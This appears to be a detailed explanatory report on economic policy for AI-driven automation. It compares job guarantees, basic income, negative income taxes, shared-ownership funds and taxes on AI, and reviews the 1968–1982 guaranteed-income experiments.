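In October 2020 the public employment service in Lower Austria began offering a paid job to everyone in the town of Gramatneusiedl who had been unemployed for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the trial in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022) (Marienthal is part of the town). They randomly assigned 62 people to start either early or late. Those who started early had higher incomes and more financial security, and also reported more structure to their days, more social contact and higher status. Their physical health did not improve. The results are encouraging, but the trial was small, and finding suitable work for everyone may be harder in places with more than a few dozen long-term unemployed people.

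India's rural employment scheme was far larger, promising each rural household up to 100 days of paid work a year. In many places officials paid wages late or stole part of them. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced a better payment system in randomly chosen areas first, so Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar could measure the effect of running the scheme well. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023), they report that participating households' earnings rose by 14%. They found that 86% of the gain in income came from outside the scheme, because private employers had to pay more once workers had a credible alternative.

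The comparison also shows how a job guarantee can fail, since the other areas had the same legal promise without the same benefits. Public jobs need managers, materials and something useful to do, so they cost more per person than sending people a cheque equal to their wage. Plenty of care and repair work needs doing today, but if machines could eventually do it better, the state would have to choose between giving people worse care and paying for work that nobody needs.

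### "The AI Layoff Trap"

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) make a different objection to basic income in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They argue that it would not stop firms from automating more than is good even for the firms themselves. Like Martin Ford, they start from the fact that workers are also customers.

In an example based on their illustrative figures, seven firms compete in an industry. A worker costs $100 per task and a machine costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and ends up $70 poorer. Workers spend half their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automated loses only $5.

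Suppose the cost of converting a task to automation rises evenly from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm weighs its $70 saving against only its own $5 loss, so it automates the 65% of tasks that cost less than $65 to convert. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35%. Profits would then be about $6.13 higher per original job than with no automation. At 65%, profits are only $1.63 higher, and more workers lose their pay.

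Even if every firm foresees this, none has a reason to hold back, because a firm that did would give up the savings while its rivals' layoffs kept reducing its sales. An agreement among the firms would fail because each would gain by breaking it. More competition makes the problem worse, whereas a monopolist would stop at 35% because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

In the model, a basic income is an equal payment to everyone out of general revenue. It makes people better off, but it raises spending by the same amount whether or not a firm lays anybody off. The firm still saves $70 and loses $5, so it still automates 65% of its tasks. If higher sales attract new firms into the industry, the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them widens.

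Payments to displaced workers are different because they replace spending that a layoff would otherwise remove. If wage insurance let workers recover 80% of their lost pay instead of 30%, each layoff would cost the industry only $10 in sales. The best joint choice for the firms would rise to automating 60% of tasks, and they would actually automate about 69%. The payments therefore close most of the gap by reducing the harm from each layoff rather than the number of layoffs. In the original example, the government would have to tax firms $30 per automated task, the amount their rivals lose in sales, to bring automation down to 35%. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only this tax closes the gap completely. Giving workers a share of profits narrows it, and a tax on profits has no effect.

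Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe several limits to these results. They model one industry of identical firms over a single period, and judge each policy only by its effect on this problem. They warn against reading their result as "a verdict on all UBI designs". They measure everything in money, which leaves out what people gain from cheaper goods. They also acknowledge that layoffs have not yet reached the scale their argument requires. They think most of their simplifications understate the problem, but assuming that owners spend nothing on the industry's products overstates it. When they drop that assumption, the gap shrinks, and it can disappear if owners spend enough.

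The result for basic income also depends on ignoring the tax that funds it. With a 40% tax on earnings, workers who lose their jobs also stop paying that tax, so a displaced worker in the example would be $42 poorer instead of $70. The industry would lose $21 in sales instead of $35, provided the government recovered the missing revenue from owners or borrowed it. The gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 18. A negative income tax with a 40% taper would do the same, because its payments rise when earnings fall. Both schemes therefore partly target displaced workers, although neither would make firms automate less.

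### Work as a source of purpose and status

Critics of basic income also argue that people need work for more than the money. The classic study is of Marienthal, a village where the textile factory that employed most people closed around 1930. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, found that after the closure villagers borrowed about half as many library books, even though they had far more free time and the library had stopped charging. Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a daily structure, contact with others outside the family, shared goals, status and regular activity.

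The most direct comparison of work with cash comes from Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), gave some refugees paid work and others about the same amount of money without work. Work improved mental wellbeing, mainly among men, but cash alone did not. Some 66% of those with work were willing to continue for no pay. People in the camps had very little else to do, so the benefit may be smaller where there are clubs, courses and places to go.

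People who chose to retire do much better than the unemployed, although Chan and colleagues found that these retirees face some risk of mental decline and perhaps a small loss of purpose. Unemployed people can become more satisfied with their lives when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to do what others expect. The expectation to work might fade if few people had jobs, but Chan and colleagues think it would last for some time, especially if some people lost their jobs to automation while others kept theirs.

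Supporters of a guaranteed income reply that it doesn't stop anyone from working. Most lottery winners keep their jobs, even after large wins. Volunteering can also provide some of the benefits of a job. These are good replies while jobs exist, because a guaranteed income then gives people more choice. Under near-full automation, people would be out of work whether they liked it or not, and the harm comes from losing a job involuntarily. Chan and colleagues conclude that purely material measures such as basic income are valuable but "highly insufficient". None of the groups they studied shows how a 22-year-old who never expected to work would fare in a society where hardly anyone worked.

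### Bargaining power and shared ownership

Workers whom an employer needs can threaten to leave or strike. If machines can replace them, they lose that threat and depend on whoever pays their income. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) compares this with states that get their revenue from oil. Their governments have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them, and the same could happen where revenue comes from AI.

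In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu makes a related criticism of the technology executives who promote basic income. They treat automation as inevitable and propose compensating people afterwards, while they keep deciding which jobs to automate. Liu points out that shops adopted self-checkout to move work onto customers, not because the machines were better than cashiers. Promising state support for displaced workers could even encourage firms to automate more aggressively.

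Supporters of cash reply that a secure income strengthens workers. The philosopher Karl Widerquist, in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), calls this "the power to say no", because people who can live without a job can refuse a bad one. The higher private wages in Andhra Pradesh support this, although the alternative there was a public job, not cash. Bagenstos (2026), in *COVID and the Great Retrenchment*, argues that universal benefits give workers more bargaining power, which gives employers strong reasons to fight them. Congress rolled back nearly all of the benefits it had expanded during the pandemic.

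Being able to refuse a job gives workers bargaining power only if an employer wants the work done. A guaranteed income can therefore strengthen workers under partial automation, but under near-full automation they would have only political power. That power can still be effective. Retired people have no labour to withhold, yet democratic governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. But pensioners are a minority that others expect to join, and many pensioners believe they have paid for what they receive.

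Shared ownership is meant to give people a stronger claim than a benefit does. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to be enthusiastic about basic income but now prefers "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", according to an interview quoted in Rajan's *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (2026). Unlike a fixed payment, a share of profits would grow if automation moved income from workers to owners. But replacing a wage takes a lot of capital. At a payout of 4% a year, a person would need $300,000 in shares to receive $12,000 annually. Altman's earlier plan for an American Equity Fund would pay about $13,500 a year after ten years, according to Liu, but that is too slow for someone who loses a job in the meantime.

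If people can sell their shares, many of the poorest will have to. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A public wealth fund that nobody can sell avoids this, but a fund that pays everyone an equal dividend is a basic income with a different source of money. Ownership can also give people a say in decisions. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require the largest AI companies to hand over half of their stock, including voting shares, to such a fund (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Citizens would then depend on whoever controlled the fund, so the rules for governing it would matter as much as its size. Liu would also give workers a voice through unions and employee ownership, though workers would have to win that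 voice while firms still need them.

### Two bills that chose work over cash

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in August 2026. It would tax AI companies to fund public jobs. Each company would pay tax on the value of the tokens it sells (the small units of text that AI models process) or on its AI revenue, whichever yields more. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives starting rates of 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue, which would rise once unemployment passed 5%.

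A new Work Protection Administration would give grants to states, cities, tribes, unions and non-profit groups to hire people for work such as building houses and caring for children and the elderly. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, the jobs would be for at least 30 hours a week, with health cover and paid family leave. Up to 20% of the money could go to training. Because the organisations would compete for grants, the bill would create jobs but not guarantee one to everyone who wants it.

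Casar's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) uses the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression, as its model. Casar argues that most people want useful work, and compares offering only retraining during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons to passengers on the Titanic. In an interview reproduced in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar also called a small basic income for everyone "dystopic". American voters, too, tend to prefer guaranteed jobs to a basic income. A tax on AI can pay for either. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of basic income, also wants to tax AI, and Yang's *Tax the Bots* lists basic income as one use for the money.

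Casar also wants the tax to discourage layoffs, since employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on AI. At its starting rates, it would barely do so. In the example above, a 3% tax on a machine that costs $30 is 90 cents, while an American employer would pay $7.65 in payroll tax on the $100 worker. Correcting the firms' incentives would take a tax of $30. The starting rates would not fund many jobs either. If AI companies had taxable revenue of $200 billion a year, a 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs at $60,000 each.

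Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. Three new taxes, on digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms, would pay into a fund to support small businesses and paid placements leading to jobs that depend on human judgment, trust or physical presence. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, which it would have to repay. In an endorsement included in Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the president of the Teamsters union praises the bill's focus on "the dignity of work". According to Roll Call, the bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

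Kelly's bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would receive at least $22,500 before the benefit stopped, nearly four times what a guaranteed income of $12,000 a year would pay over the same period.

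## What a guaranteed income costs and who would pay

The United States had 269.8 million adults in July 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion gross, about 10% of GDP (the value of everything the economy produces in a year). Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026) reports that the federal government collected $5.40 trillion and spent $7.40 trillion in the year to September 2026. The payments would therefore equal 60% of federal revenue, and the government already borrows heavily to cover its spending.

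Recipients would pay much of this money back in tax, so the net amount transferred depends on the tax rule. Automation poses a harder problem because most federal revenue depends on the wages that machines are expected to eliminate.

The $12,000 figure dates from the late 2010s, when it was roughly the poverty line for a single adult. Hoynes and Rothstein calculated that a payment of that size would cost the equivalent of about 75% of federal spending, according to Pacific Standard's *A Universal Basic Income Might Hurt Poor People More Than Help*. It would now cost the equivalent of 44% of federal spending, but $12,000 buys less than it did then. The federal poverty guideline for one person is now about $16,000, and paying every adult that much would cost $4.3 trillion, or 13.5% of GDP.

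### From gross cost to net cost

Suppose the government funds the $12,000 with a flat 20% tax on all cash income, on top of existing taxes. The table divides adults into five equal groups by income. The groups' average incomes are round numbers that roughly resemble the American distribution. They average $60,000 per adult, so a 20% tax raises the $12,000 needed for each adult. The last column shows a negative income tax with the same guarantee and a 40% taper, funded by a 7.7% tax on income above the $30,000 break-even point.

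| Fifth of adults | Average income | Basic income, 20% tax | Negative income tax, 40% taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | $4,000 | +$11,200 | +$10,400 |
| Second | $20,000 | +$8,000 | +$4,000 |
| Middle | $42,000 | +$3,600 | −$900 |
| Fourth | $70,000 | −$2,000 | −$3,100 |
| Richest | $164,000 | −$20,800 | −$10,400 |
| Net cost | | $1.23 trillion | $0.78 trillion |

The net cost of the basic income is 38% of its gross cost, or nearly 4% of GDP. The negative income tax costs less because it withdraws money faster from people on low and middle incomes. Under it, the second-poorest fifth gains half as much as under the basic income, and the richest fifth pays half as much. A basic income with a 40% tax on the first $30,000 of income and 7.7% on the rest would produce the same results as the negative income tax.

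Both calculations assume that nobody earns less or hides income because of the new tax. If taxable income fell by 5%, the 20% tax would fall about $160 billion short.

Karl Widerquist estimated a much lower net cost in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2024) of $539 billion a year, or 2.95% of a GDP of about $18 trillion. The scheme has a gross cost of $3.415 trillion. It pays $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child and takes back 50 cents of each dollar that recipients earn. Widerquist also compares payments and taxes by family, so he would count a couple with one rich spouse and one with no earnings as net payers. The table above counts the spouse with no earnings as a net recipient.

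### Why replacing benefits can hurt poor households

*Small Dollar Demonstration Projects Can't Hide Guaranteed Income Program Cost* (2024), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, calls national schemes "impossibly expensive" and points out that most proposals would add them to existing benefits. Replacing those benefits would save money, but many people who now rely on them would be worse off.

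Social Security is the largest example. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, expected in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) that the programme would cost $1.67 trillion that year. Abolishing it would pay for half of the basic income. But the average retired worker receives about $25,000 a year in benefits and would lose more than half of that, even after receiving the basic income.

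Poor families with children could lose too. A single parent of two who earns $15,000 might get about $6,000 from the Earned Income Tax Credit, $1,900 from the child tax credit and $6,500 in food stamps. Replacing this $14,400 with a guaranteed income of $12,000 would leave the family $2,400 worse off before any new tax, while a childless adult who now gets nothing would gain the full $12,000.

Existing benefits concentrate money on people with low incomes, children or disabilities, while an equal payment would spread the same money over everyone. Hoynes and Rothstein found that a basic income would send a much larger share of transfers to childless adults and middle-income households than current programmes do. Brookings (2019) argues for targeted payments for this reason. This objection to a basic income is weaker if the government keeps the benefits that pay more than the basic income,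 but then it keeps much of their cost and paperwork.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested replacing existing benefits with a basic income in *Basic Income as a Policy Option* (2017). Its simulations for Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom abolished most cash benefits for people below retirement age, along with tax-free allowances, and divided the money equally. The payment came to about half the poverty line in Finland and France, a third in Britain and a fifth in Italy. Some people rose out of poverty, mostly those whom existing benefits had missed, and others fell into it. The simulations use the tax and benefit rules of the mid-2010s and assume that nobody changes how much they work.

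### Long-run effects on skills

*Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (2024), by Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández, models what happens when people grow up expecting a guaranteed income and the taxes that fund it, which simulations of a single year leave out. In its model of the US economy, parents invest in their children's skills, young people decide whether to go to college, and workers sometimes lose their jobs. The government then pays every household an income at the poverty line.

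Most adults alive at the time would vote for the scheme, especially older workers without a degree. Later generations would be better off without it, because higher taxes reduce the reward for learning skills. People then learn fewer skills and earn less, so the government has to raise taxes again.

Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of being out of work. This makes the scheme more useful to people whose skills have become obsolete, but Daruich and Fernández still judge it better as a transitional policy than a permanent one. Their result depends on skills continuing to raise earnings. If machines made most human skills worth little, taxing those extra earnings would do less harm but also raise less money.

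### A tax base that shrinks as the need grows

CBO projects that individual income and payroll taxes will bring in 82% of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax only 7%. Some of the income tax falls on pensions and investments, but wages are by far the largest base. They make up 42% of GDP, compared with 11% for domestic corporate profits.

With wages at 42% of GDP, a tax on wages alone would need a rate of 24% to fund the $12,000 basic income. If automation halved wages to 21% of GDP, the rate would have to rise to 48%. If wages fell to 10% of GDP, even a 100% tax on them would not raise enough.

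A second problem with a negative income tax is that its payments grow as earnings fall. If automation halved every income in the table above, and the other half went to company profits that the tax doesn't cover, net payments would rise from $0.78 trillion to $1.23 trillion. Much less income above $30,000 would be left to tax, so the rate on it would have to rise from 7.7% to 40%.

The alternative is to tax profits. Today a basic income of $3.24 trillion would take 91% of domestic corporate profits. If profits gained everything that wages lost and rose to 32% of GDP, the same basic income would take just under a third of them. The government would also have to replace the revenue it lost as wages fell, including about $0.9 trillion from payroll taxes. A tax on profits could realistically fund a full basic income only once automation is far advanced, which is too late to help the first people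 who lose their jobs.

Corporate profits are already growing quickly. They rose by $590 billion, at an annual rate, over the second and third quarters of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Taking half of this increase would pay for about 9% of the basic income.

In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income in an AI-Automated Economy* (2025), Aran Nayebi calculated how productive AI would have to become to fund a basic income. The model assumes that no new jobs appear and that the state receives a fixed share of the profits from AI. If that share is 15%, AI needs to be five to seven times as productive as existing automation to fund payments worth 11% of GDP, slightly more than the example here. If the share is 33%, AI needs to be only three times as productive.

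More competition between AI companies raises Nayebi's threshold, because it lowers their prices and leaves less profit to share. Customers gain from the lower prices, but a person with no income still can't buy much. METR's time horizons and other measures of AI ability don't show how close the economy is to the threshold, because a model can handle much longer tasks without bringing in proportionally more profit.

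### Taxes on profits, wealth and spending

If taxes on wages can't cover the cost, the choice of another tax depends on whether it discourages people from building the machines that produce the income and on how easily owners can avoid it.

A corporate tax need not discourage investment if firms can deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on machines that bring in $110 million a year later, a 10% return. With a 25% tax, the deduction saves the firm $25 million, so the machines cost it $75 million. It keeps $82.5 million after tax, which is still a 10% return. US law already allows this immediate deduction for most equipment.

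But such a tax raises little during an investment boom. CBO expects corporate tax revenue to fall from 1.5% of GDP in 2025 to 1.2% in 2036. Companies can also avoid the tax by assigning patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying it large fees to use them.

A wealth tax discourages investment more than its low rate suggests. If shares return 5% a year, a 2% annual wealth tax takes 40% of the return. Wossnig's simulation includes estimates that a 2% tax would reduce the wealth owners declare by about 1.5% and eventually move about 4% of household shareholdings abroad. Even with these responses, wealth taxes in the simulation cut the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.63 to about 0.15. The coefficient is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. A basic income funded by income tax hardly changed it. The simulation assumes full investment,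 however, so it can't test how much a wealth tax would slow growth.

A tax on consumption avoids that risk if its rate stays constant. With a 25% sales tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax. If the $100 is saved for a year at 5% interest, it becomes $105 and buys goods worth $84, so the saver can still buy 5% more by waiting. American consumers spend about two-thirds of GDP, so a tax of roughly 15% on all of that spending would pay for the basic income. Governments usually exempt rent, health care and some food, so the rate would have to be higher. If prices rose by 15%, the $12,000 would also buy only what about $10,400 buys now.

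Consumption taxes are hard for companies to avoid because they apply where the customer lives. Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so the tax takes a larger share of it, but an equal payment to everyone more than makes up for this. Someone who spends $20,000 would pay about $2,600 of it in tax and receive $12,000. But owners who reinvest their income instead of spending it can put off the tax indefinitely.

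In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) describe research that favours consumption taxes while wages are declining. They add that these taxes could fail under full automation if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Governments would then have to tax capital directly.

### Taxing land, energy and AI

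Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it in response to a tax, so economists have long favoured taxing it. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of national income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. In the United States that is at most about $1.6 trillion a year, so even a 100% tax on it would pay for only half of the basic income. To tax land alone, assessors also have to separate its value from the value of the buildings on it.

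Electricity is easy to meter, and a tax on it would encourage companies to build more efficient chips and models, but also to build data centres in other countries.

Several Americans proposed taxes on AI use in 2025 and 2026. According to Wossnig, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo proposed a 10% surcharge, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a 3% levy on revenue. These taxes would raise little compared with the cost of a basic income. If AI companies sold $200 billion of services a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $20 billion, or $74 per adult.

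A fixed tax per token has further problems, as Dave Friedman pointed out in reply to Cuban. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could use fewer tokens for the same work. Friedman also estimated that token prices fall roughly 200-fold a year. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of a $10 price, but after such a fall the price would be 5 cents and the tax would be 20 times the price. Taxing a percentage of revenue, as in the Casar bill, avoids this. He also objected that taxing American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones. Taxing AI where customers use it, whoever supplies it, would deal with that.

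Growiec and colleagues have a more basic reason to doubt taxes on AI software. In their model, all production requires both physical machines and the thinking that directs them. While people still do some essential part of the thinking, their labor is scarce and earns a good share of the income. Once AI can do all of it, companies can copy the software onto any suitable machine at almost no cost, so the number of chips and robots limits output, and nearly all income goes to their owners. A tax on AI services might reduce inequality at first, but its base would eventually disappear, while a tax on chips and robots would cover a growing share of the economy.

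Wossnig reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In Wossnig's model, the lasting profit comes from owning the AI software and charging others to use it, so taxes on robots or computing power largely miss it. The models differ mainly in their assumptions about competition. Growiec and colleagues expect abundant software to become cheap, whereas Wossnig assumes that its owners can keep charging well above cost. Rapidly falling token prices support Growiec and colleagues' view, but a company with a clearly better model may still be able to charge a high price for it. Until that becomes clearer, a tax on companies' profits is safer than one on tokens or robots, because it applies wherever the profit ends up.

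Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan to sell permits for building chips and robots and distribute the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Companies would pay before they built anything, so the charge would be harder to dodge, but countries would have to agree on a total and inspect each other's factories.

The payment has to grow with the economy, whichever tax funds it. If average income doubled while the payment stayed at $12,000, the payment would fall from 20% of average income to 10%. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases. Income from shares doesn't need this adjustment, but the group's main argument for giving people shares is that it makes ownership more equal, while a tax only redistributes the income.

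### What Sanders's AI fund would pay

Bernie Sanders's bill would take half the stock of every AI company with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), a release from the senator's office, estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year. The annual payout would be $350 billion, or $1,024 for each of the 341.8 million people in the United States.

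The fund would pay each person about $85 a month, or 6% of the poverty guideline for someone living alone. A family of four would receive about $4,100 a year, roughly an eighth of its guideline. Each person's annual payment would be close to the $1,000 that Alaska's oil-funded scheme paid each resident in 2025. To pay every adult $12,000 a year, the fund would need to be worth about $65 trillion, twice the country's GDP. If it grew by 10% a year after paying its dividend, it would take 23 years to reach that size.

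Even the $1,000 is uncertain. The bill would allow the government to use the money for health care, education and housing as well as direct payments, according to a summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not yet profitable.

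The $7 trillion estimate uses share prices from before any such law. Those prices would probably fall if investors expected a public commission to block profitable decisions, as the bill intends it to. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but if their shares lost half their value, the dividend would also fall by half.

Taking half of an existing company can't undo the investment that built it, but the bill would also apply to new companies once they reached $200 million in sales. Investors in a start-up would know that they would lose half of their stake if it succeeded, so some would put their money elsewhere, and some firms would stay just below the threshold. A company that registered abroad would still be covered if it kept the same majority of shareholders or still ran the business from the United States. The bill could do little about rivals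 that were foreign from the start.

### When the machines' owners are abroad

The United States can at least tax many of the largest AI companies, because they are American. Most countries would have to support their displaced workers without being able to tax the firms that gained from automation.

Suppose an accounting firm in Britain pays an American company £20 million a year for software that replaces staff who cost £50 million a year. In rich countries, about a third of the cost of employing someone goes to the government in tax, so the British government loses nearly £17 million. The firm's profit rises by £30 million, and at a rate of 25% it pays £7.5 million more in corporation tax. The government is about £9 million a year worse off, just when the former staff need support. The £20 million fee leaves the country without any British tax, because the firm deducts it as a business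 cost.

A wealth tax on British residents would not reach the American owners, and a tax on robots or data centres would reach only those in Britain. Wossnig finds that only taxes charged at the source of the payment work in this situation, such as a withholding tax, which the British firm would deduct from the fee before sending it, or a digital services tax on what foreign companies earn from British customers. But in this example a 10% withholding tax would recover only £2 million, and a 3% digital services tax only £0.6 million. If customers had no good alternative, the AI company could also pass the tax on to them through a higher price.

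Other governments can make these taxes difficult to impose. The tax treaty between Britain and the United States generally rules out withholding tax on royalties. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

If AI companies can raise their licence fees as automation spreads, the fees reach a quarter of national output in Wossnig's simulation, or almost half in the most extreme case, instead of staying at an eighth. Foreigners then eventually own nearly all of the importing country's capital.

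Countries that export office work have even less to tax. If an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with American software, no sale takes place in the Philippines, so the country would collect nothing from a withholding tax or a digital services tax. Supporting those workers from AI profits would require the United States to share its revenue. The $350 billion from Sanders's fund, divided among everyone in the world, would come to about $43 per person a year.

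## How the negative income tax experiments of 1968–1982 affected work and family

A guaranteed income costs more if it leads people to earn less, because payments rise and tax revenue falls. Between 1968 and 1982, researchers in the United States and Canada ran five experiments to measure the effect on earnings. They paid a negative income tax to some low-income families for several years and compared them with similar families who were eligible only for the existing welfare system.

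The families who received payments worked less. Supporters called the reduction modest, while opponents called it unacceptable. An early finding that the payments also broke up marriages did great political damage, though later research has undermined that finding.

### Who took part and what they could receive

The idea of an experiment came from Heather Ross, an economics graduate student who spent the summer of 1965 at the president's Council of Economic Advisers. Officials in the government's new antipoverty office wanted a negative income tax, but many politicians believed it would make poor people idle, and existing data couldn't show whether they were right. *Economic Response to a Guaranteed Annual Income* (Hum and Simpson, 1993) reports that officials called the first trial a "work-incentive experiment" because the name suggested a more favorable outcome.

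The American figures in the table come mainly from Burtless (1986), in *The Work Response*. The family counts include the comparison families. Income limits and American guarantees are percentages of the poverty line.

| Experiment | Families | Who could take part | Guarantee | Taper rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | Couples with incomes up to 150% | 50–125% | 30–70% | 3 years |
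| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | Mostly couples, up to 150% | 50–100% | 30–70% | 3 years |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | Black families, over half headed by single mothers, at first up to 240% | 77% or 101% | 40% or 60% | 3 years |
| Seattle and Denver, 1970–82 | 4,800 | Couples and single mothers, up to 325% | 92–135% | 50–80%, falling with income in some plans | 3 or 5 years for most |
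| Winnipeg (Mincome), 1974–78 | 1,187 | Low-income couples, single parents and single people | C$3,800–5,800 a year | 35%, 50% or 75% | 3 years |

Mincome, short for the Manitoba Basic Annual Income Experiment, also covered some scattered rural families and the whole town of Dauphin.

Each experiment tested several combinations of guarantee and taper. The Seattle–Denver plans were the most generous, with an average guarantee of about 115% of the poverty line. Burtless thought no feasible national reform could match that. Stephens (2007) reports in *Are There Treatment Duration Differences* that about 60% of the Seattle–Denver households also took part in a job-training experiment. This overlap later made the results harder to interpret.

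### How much less people worked

*A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings* (Robins 1985) averaged the results of the four American experiments, and so did Burtless. Hum and Simpson compared these averages with their own estimates for Winnipeg. The table shows the change in hours worked per year.

| Group | US average, Robins | US average, Burtless | Winnipeg, Hum and Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
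| Husbands | −89 (5%) | −119 (7%) | −17 (1%), including single men |
| Wives | −117 (21%) | −93 (17%) | −15 (3%) |
| Single mothers | −123 (13%) | −133 (17%) | −79 (7%) |

By Robins's figures, husbands would have worked about 1,780 hours a year without the payments, or 34 hours a week. They worked 5% less with them, a drop of 1.7 hours a week, or about two weeks of full-time work a year. Wives cut their hours by 21%, but this came to only about three weeks a year, because many had no job and the average for all wives was only about 555 hours. Single mothers also worked about three weeks less.

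Young people reduced their work the most of any group, by about four weeks, or 160 hours. Few of them worked full-time, so their percentage reduction was far larger than that of husbands.

People who had jobs mostly kept their usual hours. In Gary and in Seattle–Denver, the reduction in work came mainly from people who spent longer between jobs or left the labour force for a time. None of the experiments produced a mass withdrawal from work.

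The reduction in work varied a good deal between experiments. In Burtless's figures, husbands worked 1% less in New Jersey and 9% less in Seattle–Denver. More generous plans gave people more reason to work less, and the larger Seattle–Denver sample made the effect easier to detect. Hum and Simpson found that researchers could reliably distinguish only the Seattle–Denver results from chance.

Economists had expected a stronger reaction to the taper. Earlier studies had estimated the substitution effect by comparing people on different wages. On average, they implied that a 10% cut in take-home hourly pay, with total income unchanged, would reduce men's hours by almost 3% and women's by 20%. The experiments implied reductions of less than 1% for men and little more than 1% for women. Economists using the older methods had probably mistaken the effects of other differences between high-paid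 and low-paid women for an effect of pay.

### How much of the money replaced earnings

Even a small drop in working hours can offset much of what a scheme pays out. In the Seattle–Denver experiment, couples on the negative income tax received about $2,700 a year more in benefits than the comparison families, in 1985 dollars, but earned almost $1,800 less. Their total income therefore rose by only about $900, or $1 for every $3 of extra benefits.

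This is partly because of the taper, which cut payments by an average of about 50 cents for each extra dollar earned, so the $1,800 fall in earnings raised payments by $900. If nobody had worked less, the extra benefits would have cost $1,800 and raised incomes by the same amount. Single mothers' earnings fell by 39% of what they received, compared with 68% for couples.

Analysts used the Seattle–Denver results to predict the effects of a less generous national scheme. With a guarantee of 75% of the poverty line and a 50% taper, lower earnings would offset 58% of the added cost in one simulation and 31% in another. The simulations differ mainly in their assumptions about how generous the old welfare system was. The $12,000 guarantee in the earlier examples is also about 75% of today's poverty guideline for a single adult.

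The simulations also support Moffitt's point that a lower taper need not raise total work. With a guarantee at the poverty line, couples who received payments would work 10% less under a 50% taper and 21% less under a 70% taper. But across all couples, work would fall by 3.5% under the 50% taper and 1.5% under the 70% taper. The lower taper would reach 39% of couples, compared with 15% for the higher one. These estimates of work exclude the response of the taxpayers who would fund the scheme. Burtless cites one simulation in which those taxpayers work more to make up for the higher tax, enough to outweigh the reduction among recipients.

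### Why the estimates are uncertain

Recipients, unlike comparison families, had a reason to hide earnings, because a family that reported less income received a larger payment. Researchers in Gary and Seattle–Denver checked what people told interviewers against employers' reports to the unemployment insurance system. With this check, the fall in earnings disappeared entirely in Gary and almost disappeared among wives in Seattle–Denver, where the estimates for husbands and single mothers needed only a small correction. Some of the apparent loss of work was therefore unreported work. Burtless points out that unreported work cost taxpayers just as much as a real reduction in work, though a national tax office might catch more of it than the researchers did.

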